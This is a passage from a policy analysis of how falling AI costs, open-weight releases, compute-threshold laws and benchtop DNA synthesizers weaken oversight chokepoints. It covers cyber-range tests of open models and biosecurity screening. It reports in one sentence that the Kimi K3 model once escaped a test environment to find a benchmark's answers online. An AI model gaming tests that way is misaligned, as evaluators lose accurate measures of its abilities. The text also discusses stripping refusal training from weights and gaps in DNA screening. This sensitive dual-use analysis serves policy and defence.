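where *C*ₛ belongs to the small spender and *C*ₗ to the large one. Suppose α is 0.15 and progress in chips and algorithms multiplies everyone's effective compute by four each year. The small spender's effective compute then grows fourfold a year and the large spender's 14.4-fold. The gap in loss widens for about three and a half years and then narrows. After ten years it is less than half its maximum, even though the large spender has by then raised its annual budget to more than 300,000 times that of its rival.

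This convergence comes largely from the choice of measure. Loss has a floor, which has the same effect as the performance ceilings that Fogelson and colleagues examined. A small difference in loss could still separate a model that completes a long task from one that fails. The loss from initial training also doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards. Jared Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

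The MIT researchers acknowledge that their data on commercial models, which show rapid convergence among those with fixed running budgets, are sparse. They also acknowledge that models trained on synthetic data might go beyond imitating human writing, and that a small advantage can decide contests between AI systems.

The dispute about convergence matters most for frontier targets. A fixed-capability target only requires one level of ability to become affordable, which can happen even if the gap to the best models never closes.

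Strong evidence from several independent groups, covering image recognition, translation and language models, shows that the cost of matching existing AI capabilities falls over time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, performed at least as well as Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of the time, with about a tenth of the chip hours, although the two companies used different chips. The speed of the fall is much less certain, since a modest change in the assumed rate can raise the estimated cost from $160,000 to several million dollars. The best recent examples come from companies with expert staff, so they show what it costs a competent organisation to catch up but are weak evidence of what it would cost a lone amateur.

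### Rules that count operations

Some laws determine which AI models to monitor by the number of operations used to train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

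In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, such a rule measures the output of *f*ₕ, while the danger depends on *p*. When chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁶ operations, so the law covers more of them. A run of that size costs about $140 million at the chip price assumed above, and would cost half as much after one more doubling in price-performance. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because developers who need fewer operations to reach the same ability can fall below the law's threshold. Barnett raised this problem about compute limits in general. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. The state would have to divide its threshold by six every year to keep covering models of the same ability.

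Some leading models already fall below the threshold. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a forum discussion, backslashN's Shortform (2026), an Anthropic employee clarified that the figure included the later stages of training.

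Anthropic's models had been below this line before. In early 2025, the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Most of the 2026 models were far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but were still below the line. A fixed limit on operations doesn't stop performance from rising, because the performance effect continues below it.

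In the same forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind leading models, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably exceptions that had used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ and that newer methods might cut this threefold. A developer would then still need about 10²⁶ operations to match it, so a monitor watching for runs of that size could catch the attempt. Another year of similar progress would bring the requirement below that threshold.

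The discussion began with a worry about Plan A, which proposed making algorithmic advances public because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. One participant concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a model is above or below the threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, and Nesov had to revise an estimate for one group of them downwards. California has asked its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria, which include whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered and whether developers can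 tell before training begins. A count of operations does well on the second criterion because a developer plans its computing budget in advance, but poorly on the first if the developer keeps the count secret.

A regulator could instead set the limit on performance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pause at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, because a more efficient developer would reach it with less compute. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A model could gain dangerous skills in reinforcement learning without any change in its pretraining loss. The proposal also relies on companies to measure their own models and choose to stop, and an unknown developer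 reproducing a three-year-old model in a rented data centre would not have committed to do so.

Reason Foundation notes that SB 53 also has a revenue test, which counts a frontier developer as large if it takes in more than $500 million. Size tests like this suit rules aimed at the frontier because they can keep the richest companies under supervision however efficient their algorithms become, provided the law doesn't also require them to cross a fixed compute line. They are of little use for rules aimed at a fixed level of capability once training is cheap, because the developers who then matter may have no revenue.

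## What changes when model weights are published

An individual with $10,000 would have to wait 4.3 years to train a copy of today's $100 million model, even with algorithms improving sixfold a year. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the same person can start using it that day. Users pay only for the computing time to run a copy, because the developer has already paid for the training.

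A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface.

### What the developer can no longer do

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer controls. The developer can log the request, check it with a classifier (a program that looks for signs of misuse), ban the customer, repair a safeguard that users have bypassed, or withdraw the model. A government that supervises a handful of such companies can therefore influence what millions of users are able to do.

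Publishing the weights ends this arrangement. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes the loss of control as permanent, because people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody else can monitor. A developer who discovers a month later that the model is dangerous can warn people, but can't get the copies back. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The news site Forkast reports that the download is 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

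Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Every copy of the weights includes this training, but people who have the weights can modify the model to undo it. AISI says this is often easy, and altered versions with almost no safeguards are already circulating.

Licence terms have a similar weakness. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to the model. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect may well obey it, but someone planning a crime has no reason to.

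Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that most thinking about AI policy assumes that a few companies run the powerful models and that governments can intervene at those companies. He expected a model like K3 to change this completely once its weights were public. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and competes with Moonshot, but AISI has no such commercial interest and describes the same loss of control.

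Developers have commercial reasons to keep publishing. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says that companies which publish their weights "still make money in a number of ways". Moonshot, for example, can keep selling subscriptions and access through its own interface.

### How long open models take to catch up

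The lag is the time between a closed model's first reaching some level of ability and an open model's reaching the same level. For a test score *s*, it is

*L*(*s*) = *t*ₒ(*s*) − *t*꜀(*s*)

where *t*꜀ is the date on which a closed model first achieved the score and *t*ₒ is the date on which an open model did. If a closed model first scores 60 per cent in January and an open model does so in May, the lag at that score is four months.

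This measure shows how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now. The lead of today's best closed model may turn out to be longer or shorter, and nobody can know its length until an open model matches that model.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open models trailed closed models by three months on average. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

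The lag in hacking ability appears to be somewhat longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied Epoch AI's method to computer security alone. The leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Earlier in the year, the research group Lyptus had estimated a lag of 5.7 months from 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

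These figures are too close together, and come from tests that are too different, to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. All of them are well under a year.

### Testing open models on hacking

AISI's July study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

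The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish without human help. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, and AISI recorded how far it got.

AISI used these tests to estimate a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The table lists the closest matches and one that AISI added later in the year.

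| Open model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Three newer ranges | About 4 months |

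The open models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices, so someone who rents or owns the hardware may pay more or less.

Kimi K3 came out while AISI was finishing this work, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open model for hacking when it was released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17, and the most capable American models step 28.5.

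The gap was wider in a test of whether models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The best models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

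In one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, however, K3 completed all 32 steps. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3 was much less reliable than two closed models, which had finished the range in six and seven attempts out of ten, but this may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance that at least one will work. This is only a rough estimate, because one success in ten is weak evidence of the true rate. The range also has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas repeated failures on a real network might alert the owner.

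In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had ever recorded. In July it was unclear whether open models would reproduce those advances, but by December open models had improved again. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open model to match Mythos 5 on three new and better-defended ranges, although neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the open models' lag had broadly held. Even with a constant lag, the abilities available to everyone keep rising, and that rise is what matters for a target that requires a fixed level of capability.

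Governments also have little time to act before weights are published. Moonshot offered K3 through its own services on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their findings on 23 July, four days before the planned release. Moonshot again allowed about 12 days for K3.1 Pro, and AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 appeared about a month after the weights. If testers had found something alarming by then, they could have warned defenders but not stopped the release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for hacking risks before release, but it doesn't yet cover open models.

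### Why the real lag may be longer

Open models are probably less capable than their scores on public benchmarks suggest. When the questions are public, they can end up in the training data, and a developer can tune a model to do well on them. An analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. The two groups of benchmarks test different abilities, which could explain some of the difference. Clark suspected that K3 had been tuned this way, because it had excellent scores but seemed brittle in other ways. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 once escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

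Open models also do worse on long tasks, which may resemble real attacks more closely than short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks but almost seven behind on The Last Ones. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 recovered from failed approaches much more consistently than GLM-5.2. K3 made some headway on Irregular's harder set of problems but solved none.

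The lag between closed and open models is usually measured from when the closed model goes on sale or is announced, but the company may have been using it internally for months by then. Suppose a developer tests a model for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release. The measured lag is four months, but the capability has existed for seven. The three extra months help with defence only if the developer recognises what the model can do and tells somebody who can act on it.

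The practical lag may also be shorter. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. In the joint assessment of K3, the testers measured the American models' full ability by switching off their safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. For a criminal, an open model that always complies may be more useful than a better closed model that refuses, or whose provider reports the request or closes the account.

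These figures also cover only general ability and hacking. AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, so the figures don't show how far open models trail in, say, helping someone grow a virus.

None of these corrections changes the order of magnitude. Even a ten-month lag is much shorter than the 4.3 years that the individual with $10,000 would have to wait to train a copy.

### What it costs to run a copy

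Free weights are of little use to someone without the hardware to run them, and the best open models are very large. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 44 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards, at 32 gigabytes each. At $2,500 a card, these would cost $110,000, not including the equipment to connect them. A criminal gang or a small company could afford that, but few individuals could.

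Most users don't need to buy the machines, because many companies rent out computing time or run open models for their customers. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on a popular web browser for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who rents is visible to the company that owns the machines, which could in principle check its customers. But there are many such companies, and if one turns a user away, the user can take the weights to another.

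Smaller models remove even this obstacle. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best closed models from six to twelve months earlier. Anyone with a good gaming computer could therefore run AI at home that matched the previous year's leading models, and no supplier would be able to see what they did with it. Epoch AI added that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real-world performance may be somewhat longer.

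That finding is now more than a year old, and models have changed a lot since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject up to October 2026, includes no newer estimate for consumer hardware. The finding was also based mostly on short questions about science and general knowledge. An attack like the one on The Last Ones requires a model to work through tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, succeeded in only one of ten attempts, and the largest model that Epoch AI considered for a gaming card had about 33 billion. It is unsafe to assume that home computers can now do what K3 did in July, or that they won't be able to within a year or two.

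### The case for publishing weights

Open models have benefits that closed ones can't easily match. A hospital or a law firm can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to a specialised task and rely on it for years, whereas the developer of a closed model may change it or shut it down. Researchers can study the inside of the model, and AISI's staff depend on this for some of their safety work. Clark worries about control but still expects widely available models to bring a boom in new businesses.

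Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The technology company Cisco has published models that search code for vulnerabilities.

The safety researcher Papadatos thinks this argument is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than the people they attack. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't replace its computer systems that fast. Both may be right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has expert engineers who can put a new model to work at once, and most hospitals don't have such engineers. The case for openness looks weaker still in biology, since a model that helps design a vaccine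 doesn't by itself produce or distribute one.

A ban on publishing would give up all these benefits to prevent a small number of people from doing harm. It would also have to apply to developers in every country, and the leading open models in these tests were Chinese. Some developers and researchers have therefore looked for a way to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

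A model that refuses a request still has the relevant knowledge, so people can get at it by modifying the weights. Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place by removing documents on the subject from the training data before training starts.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Then, acting as attackers, they tried to retrain the finished models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

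Filtering protects better than refusals do, because an attacker has to find the missing text and retrain the model on it. But the team found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt or if the model could look it up with a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, since an attacker who already has the right scientific papers can give them to the model. K3 is also about 400 times as large as the models in the experiment, and a much more capable model might infer some of the missing information from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

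Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro because it intended to publish the model's weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) connects the decision with growing fears about autonomous hacking. Constantin reports that in Moonshot's own test, which required models to exploit real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the published version solved 81 per cent.

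The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But three months earlier, K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent. The new model would have gained 57 percentage points over K3 without the cuts and gained 48 with them, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement.

This modest result has two likely causes. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training added at the end, so cuts to the added training would leave whatever K3 had already learned. Second, hacking is harder to separate from useful work than designing biological weapons is. A programmer who fixes a flaw has to understand it in much the same way as an attacker does, so a model that gets better at ordinary programming will tend to get better at hacking.

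Even a very effective filter would limit only the model the developer applied it to. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, and anyone who found K3.1 Pro too restricted could download V4.1-Flash instead. The number of people who can carry out an attack therefore depends on the most helpful model that any developer has published. Filtering would keep that number small only if every developer near the frontier filtered every model it published.

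## DNA synthesis moving from suppliers to laboratory benches

Synthetic DNA has to be manufactured, whereas anyone can copy an AI model's weights. Laboratories buy nearly all of their synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check what they are selling and to whom. Bostrom's plan would preserve this arrangement by having a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, so laboratories would not own the machines.

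Instead of ordering custom DNA from a supplier, a laboratory can make its own with a benchtop synthesizer. Several companies already sell these machines, although the established models make only short strands. If they become powerful and common, governments will either lose a chokepoint or have to build a new one into the machines.

### Checking orders instead of people

*Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, Yassif and Isaac 2023), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how companies sell synthetic DNA. A customer enters a sequence on a company's website, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. The company can run two checks first. Sequence screening compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. Customer screening establishes who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for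 the product.

Checks on the customer and on the DNA ordered work best together. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order DNA that the supplier would never send to a stranger, so the supplier needs to know who is asking. But a check on the customer alone would miss a respected scientist who orders DNA unrelated to their work.

Society can supervise many researchers without following each one by monitoring the companies that sell them DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a paper published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that only about 200 companies in the world make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. The paper compares over 200 other points at which society could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds none as promising. Almost every way of engineering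 a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and a buyer's purpose is much easier to infer from an order for DNA than from an order for pipettes. The paper was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit organisation that funds DNA screening, so it is not a neutral assessment.

According to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, including companies that make only short strands raises the number of suppliers to more than 700, and only a small fraction of these have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it. IFP would prefer companies not to advertise their screening, so that an attacker can't tell which ones to avoid.

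Free software can screen sequences. Screening customers costs more because somebody has to look into the buyer's publications and employer. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so human review adds 7 to 20 per cent to the cost of a first order and AI-assisted review adds less than 2 per cent. Even a small cost puts a company that screens at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, so some suppliers have asked governments to make screening compulsory.

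A simplified calculation shows why patchy screening achieves little. Suppose an attacker can't tell which companies screen, and those that do catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders. If a share *c* of companies screen, a single order gets through with probability *s* = 1 − 0.9*c*. Suppose also that half of all blocked orders end the plot, because the attacker gives up or the police make an arrest, and that otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is then

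*P* = 2*s* ÷ (1 + *s*)

*P* is 95 per cent when 10 per cent of companies screen, 90 per cent when 20 per cent do, 44 per cent when 80 per cent do, and 18 per cent when all do. The inputs are invented, but a more detailed model that the Sentinel Bio team built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande also shows little benefit from low coverage and rapid improvement once more than 50 or 60 per cent of companies screen. The team therefore wants over 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030.

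The calculation also depends heavily on what happens after a company blocks an order. If nobody reports the attempt, an attacker who never gives up will eventually succeed unless coverage is perfect. Screening also has weaknesses that its supporters are still working to fix. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped.

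### What changes when the laboratory owns the machine

A DNA supplier sees every order, but the maker of a benchtop synthesizer may deal with a customer only once, when it sells the machine. Unless the machine has its own controls, the owner can then enter any sequence without telling anybody. Although owning a machine does not by itself make someone capable of an attack, it can replace a long series of checks on individual orders with a single check at the time of sale.

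Honest users have good reasons to want benchtop synthesizers. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) gives the example of a researcher who needs 12,000 bases of DNA (bases are the "letters" of the genetic code). A supplier quotes her $7,500 and 40 business days. A machine that did the job overnight would save her about two months. A drug company may also want a machine so that it can keep its sequences secret. Carter and colleagues expect this confidentiality to conflict with oversight, since it could also hide the production of pathogen DNA.

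So far, cost has limited demand for benchtop machines. In 2024, DNA Script's SYNTAX machine cost $292,000 and made up to 96 strands at a time, of up to 120 bases each. For the same price, a laboratory could place about 1,400 to 4,200 typical orders for gene-length DNA, which is too long for the machine to make. A laboratory that bought the machine would also have to keep buying chemical supplies for it. Mail-order companies sell DNA close to cost, and sometimes below it, and they can adopt many of the same technical improvements as the machine makers.

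### Forecasts and the machines on sale

For the two main assessments of benchtop synthesizers, Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 30 experts, including people from the manufacturers, and IFP worked with professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus. The ranges in the right-hand column run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so the forecasters thought the true figure was about as likely to fall inside the range as outside it.

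| | Carter and colleagues (May 2023) | IFP (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest DNA that machines made reliably at the time | 200 bases | 120 bases |
| First machine to make about 5,000 base pairs | 2025 to 2028 | September 2028 (August 2027 to May 2030) |
| First machine to make 10,000 base pairs | Possibly 2028 to 2033 | July 2030 (July 2028 to January 2033) |
| Cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine in 2030 | No forecast | $190,000 ($112,000 to $298,000) |
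| Machines sold by 2030 that can make 1,000 base pairs | No forecast | 92 (17 to 297) |
| Machines sold by 2030 that can make 5,000 base pairs | No forecast | 54 (11 to 172) |

A machine that makes longer pieces of DNA leaves the user less assembly work. Even the best machines in these forecasts would leave some. Carter and colleagues note that the vast majority of viral genomes are between 10,000 and 200,000 base pairs long.

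It is too early to judge either set of forecasts. Carter's team thought a 5,000-base-pair machine very likely to appear by May 2028, and the Metaculus forecasters' central date is later. The evidence so far favours the later forecast. SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* describes SYNTAX as a machine for making single-stranded DNA, so at least one leading product has been reaching new countries without yet making double-stranded genes. In June 2026, IFP still called the number of installed machines small, though it expected them to spread and to make longer sequences. This evidence is weak because neither source surveys all the machines on sale, and Evonetix and Switchback Systems had both promised gene-length synthesis before 2025. The earlier forecast would still prove right if one company successfully launched a 5,000-base-pair machine in 2027.

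If the price forecast is right, these machines will spread much more slowly than AI capabilities. In 2030, the cheapest machine that can make 5,000-base-pair DNA would cost about a third less than SYNTAX did in 2024. It would be far better than SYNTAX, but still too expensive for most individuals. By contrast, the cost of matching an existing AI model may fall by three quarters in a year.

The sales forecast is also encouraging for narrow monitoring, because a government could easily keep a register of 92 machines, or even 297. The US programme for dangerous pathogens already supervises 230 organisations. But the forecast excludes machines that make shorter strands, and it stops at 2030. IFP argues that makers should build in safeguards now, because adding them to thousands of machines already in use would be much harder.

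### Screening inside the machine

Carter and colleagues recommended that every piece of DNA from a benchtop synthesizer go through sequence screening at least as strict as the minimum for mail-order DNA companies. The machine can screen the sequence itself or send it to a central server for screening.

Screening on the machine keeps the sequence private and works offline, as some secure laboratories require. But IFP's 2024 report described an entirely offline machine as ideal for an attacker. Without updates, its list of dangerous sequences becomes outdated. It can block a job, but it can't alert anyone to investigate repeated attempts. A central server can use the latest list, detect a pattern across several machines and report it.

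Both methods work only if the owner can't disable the check. IFP recommends standard computer-security measures such as tamper-evident seals, encrypted communications and a start-up process that verifies the machine's software. It doesn't expect the first generation of safeguards to stop a highly skilled attacker with unlimited access to a machine. These safeguards could still stop most people, including a student who uses the laboratory's machine after hours.

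Built-in screening can still work after a machine is resold because the software stays with the machine, though the new owner may not install updates. A market with many manufacturers is a bigger problem, because if even one sells a machine without screening, a buyer who wants to avoid screening can choose that one.

### Permission for every run

A stricter design stops the machine from starting until it receives permission to make the requested sequence. This can work even in a laboratory with no internet connection. The user submits the sequence to a central server from another computer and receives a digital certificate tied to a small hardware token. The user carries the token to the machine, which will make only the approved sequence. According to IFP, the screening organisation SecureDNA has already put this system on benchtop devices.

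Of the controls proposed for benchtop DNA synthesizers, requiring a screening service's permission for each run should hold up best after resale. A second owner needs permission just as the first did, and the service can refuse requests from a machine reported stolen. If the manufacturer goes out of business and its server shuts down, the machine stops working, whereas a machine that screens on its own would keep running with an increasingly outdated screening list. Honest owners would resent losing a $292,000 machine this way, so somebody would need to take over the service.

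*Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026), a hackathon paper, proposes that a regulator sign each approval, using hardware similar to that proposed for controlling AI chips. It also proposes physically monitoring the synthesis to detect tampering during a run. Because the paper only proposes a design, it can't show whether such a lock would work in practice. The lock would also raise a political question for any company that exports its machines, because a laboratory in one country may not accept another country's regulator deciding what it can make.

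The system depends on somebody keeping the signing keys secure and answering requests quickly. If approval took a week, the machine would lose its main advantage over mail order. A shared standard would let one service approve jobs for many manufacturers, but somebody would still have to make each manufacturer adopt it.

### Vetting buyers and tracking supplies

Manufacturers can also decide who gets a machine. US government guidance recommends that they verify their customers' legitimacy, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. IFP proposed several levels of vetting. Every buyer would have their identity checked and their name compared with government watch lists, and anyone who planned to make sequences of concern would also need a biosafety authority's approval.

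Vetting works for offline machines because it happens before delivery, but resale can easily undo it. In 2021, the maker of the BioXp, a machine that joins short pieces of DNA, discovered through its own voluntary review that distributors and resellers had passed some of its products to buyers in embargoed countries. Carter and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to keep verifying users after the first purchase. A manufacturer can do that only if the machine stays in contact or the owner has to report a sale. A buyer whom one manufacturer rejects can also try another, unless manufacturers tell each other whom they have refused.

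Another way to keep track of machines is through their supplies. SYNTAX uses DNA Script's own reagents, the chemicals and enzymes from which the machine builds DNA. If only the manufacturer sells them, every owner has to go back to it for more, including someone who bought the machine second-hand or never connects it to the internet. IFP proposed tracking reagents the way the United States tracks prescription drugs, with a signed record of the sender, recipient and date each time they change hands.

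Reagent control depends on users having no substitute. Once competitors sell compatible supplies, every supplier has to take part, and a machine that runs on common laboratory chemicals may escape the system altogether. Reagent purchases could reveal that a machine has moved or that an unknown laboratory is using one. They also show roughly how much DNA someone is making, but not which sequences, so distinguishing a vaccine project from a weapon requires checking the sequences themselves.

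All these controls need nearly every manufacturer to cooperate, and a company gains little by volunteering for an expense that its competitors avoid. Progress has been slow even among people who want the controls. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

### The law in the United States

For most of the past two decades, screening in the United States was voluntary. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes its history as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. In 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal life-science funding that researchers buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid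 Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace these rules within 90 days. Officials missed that deadline, and the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticizes the order for leaving the status of the old rules uncertain.

The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA strand), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The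 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test whether screening works. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The new policy regulates benchtop machines more strictly than the 2024 rules, which dealt with their sale. It requires a machine to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. In effect, the federal government has adopted run authorisation for the machines that its grantees buy. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

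The policy has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to private companies or individuals who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, published in July 2026, cites an estimate that 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also covers only new machines. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about misuse of the many machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or accept them in part exchange, but doesn't require them to.

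Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it. A future administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

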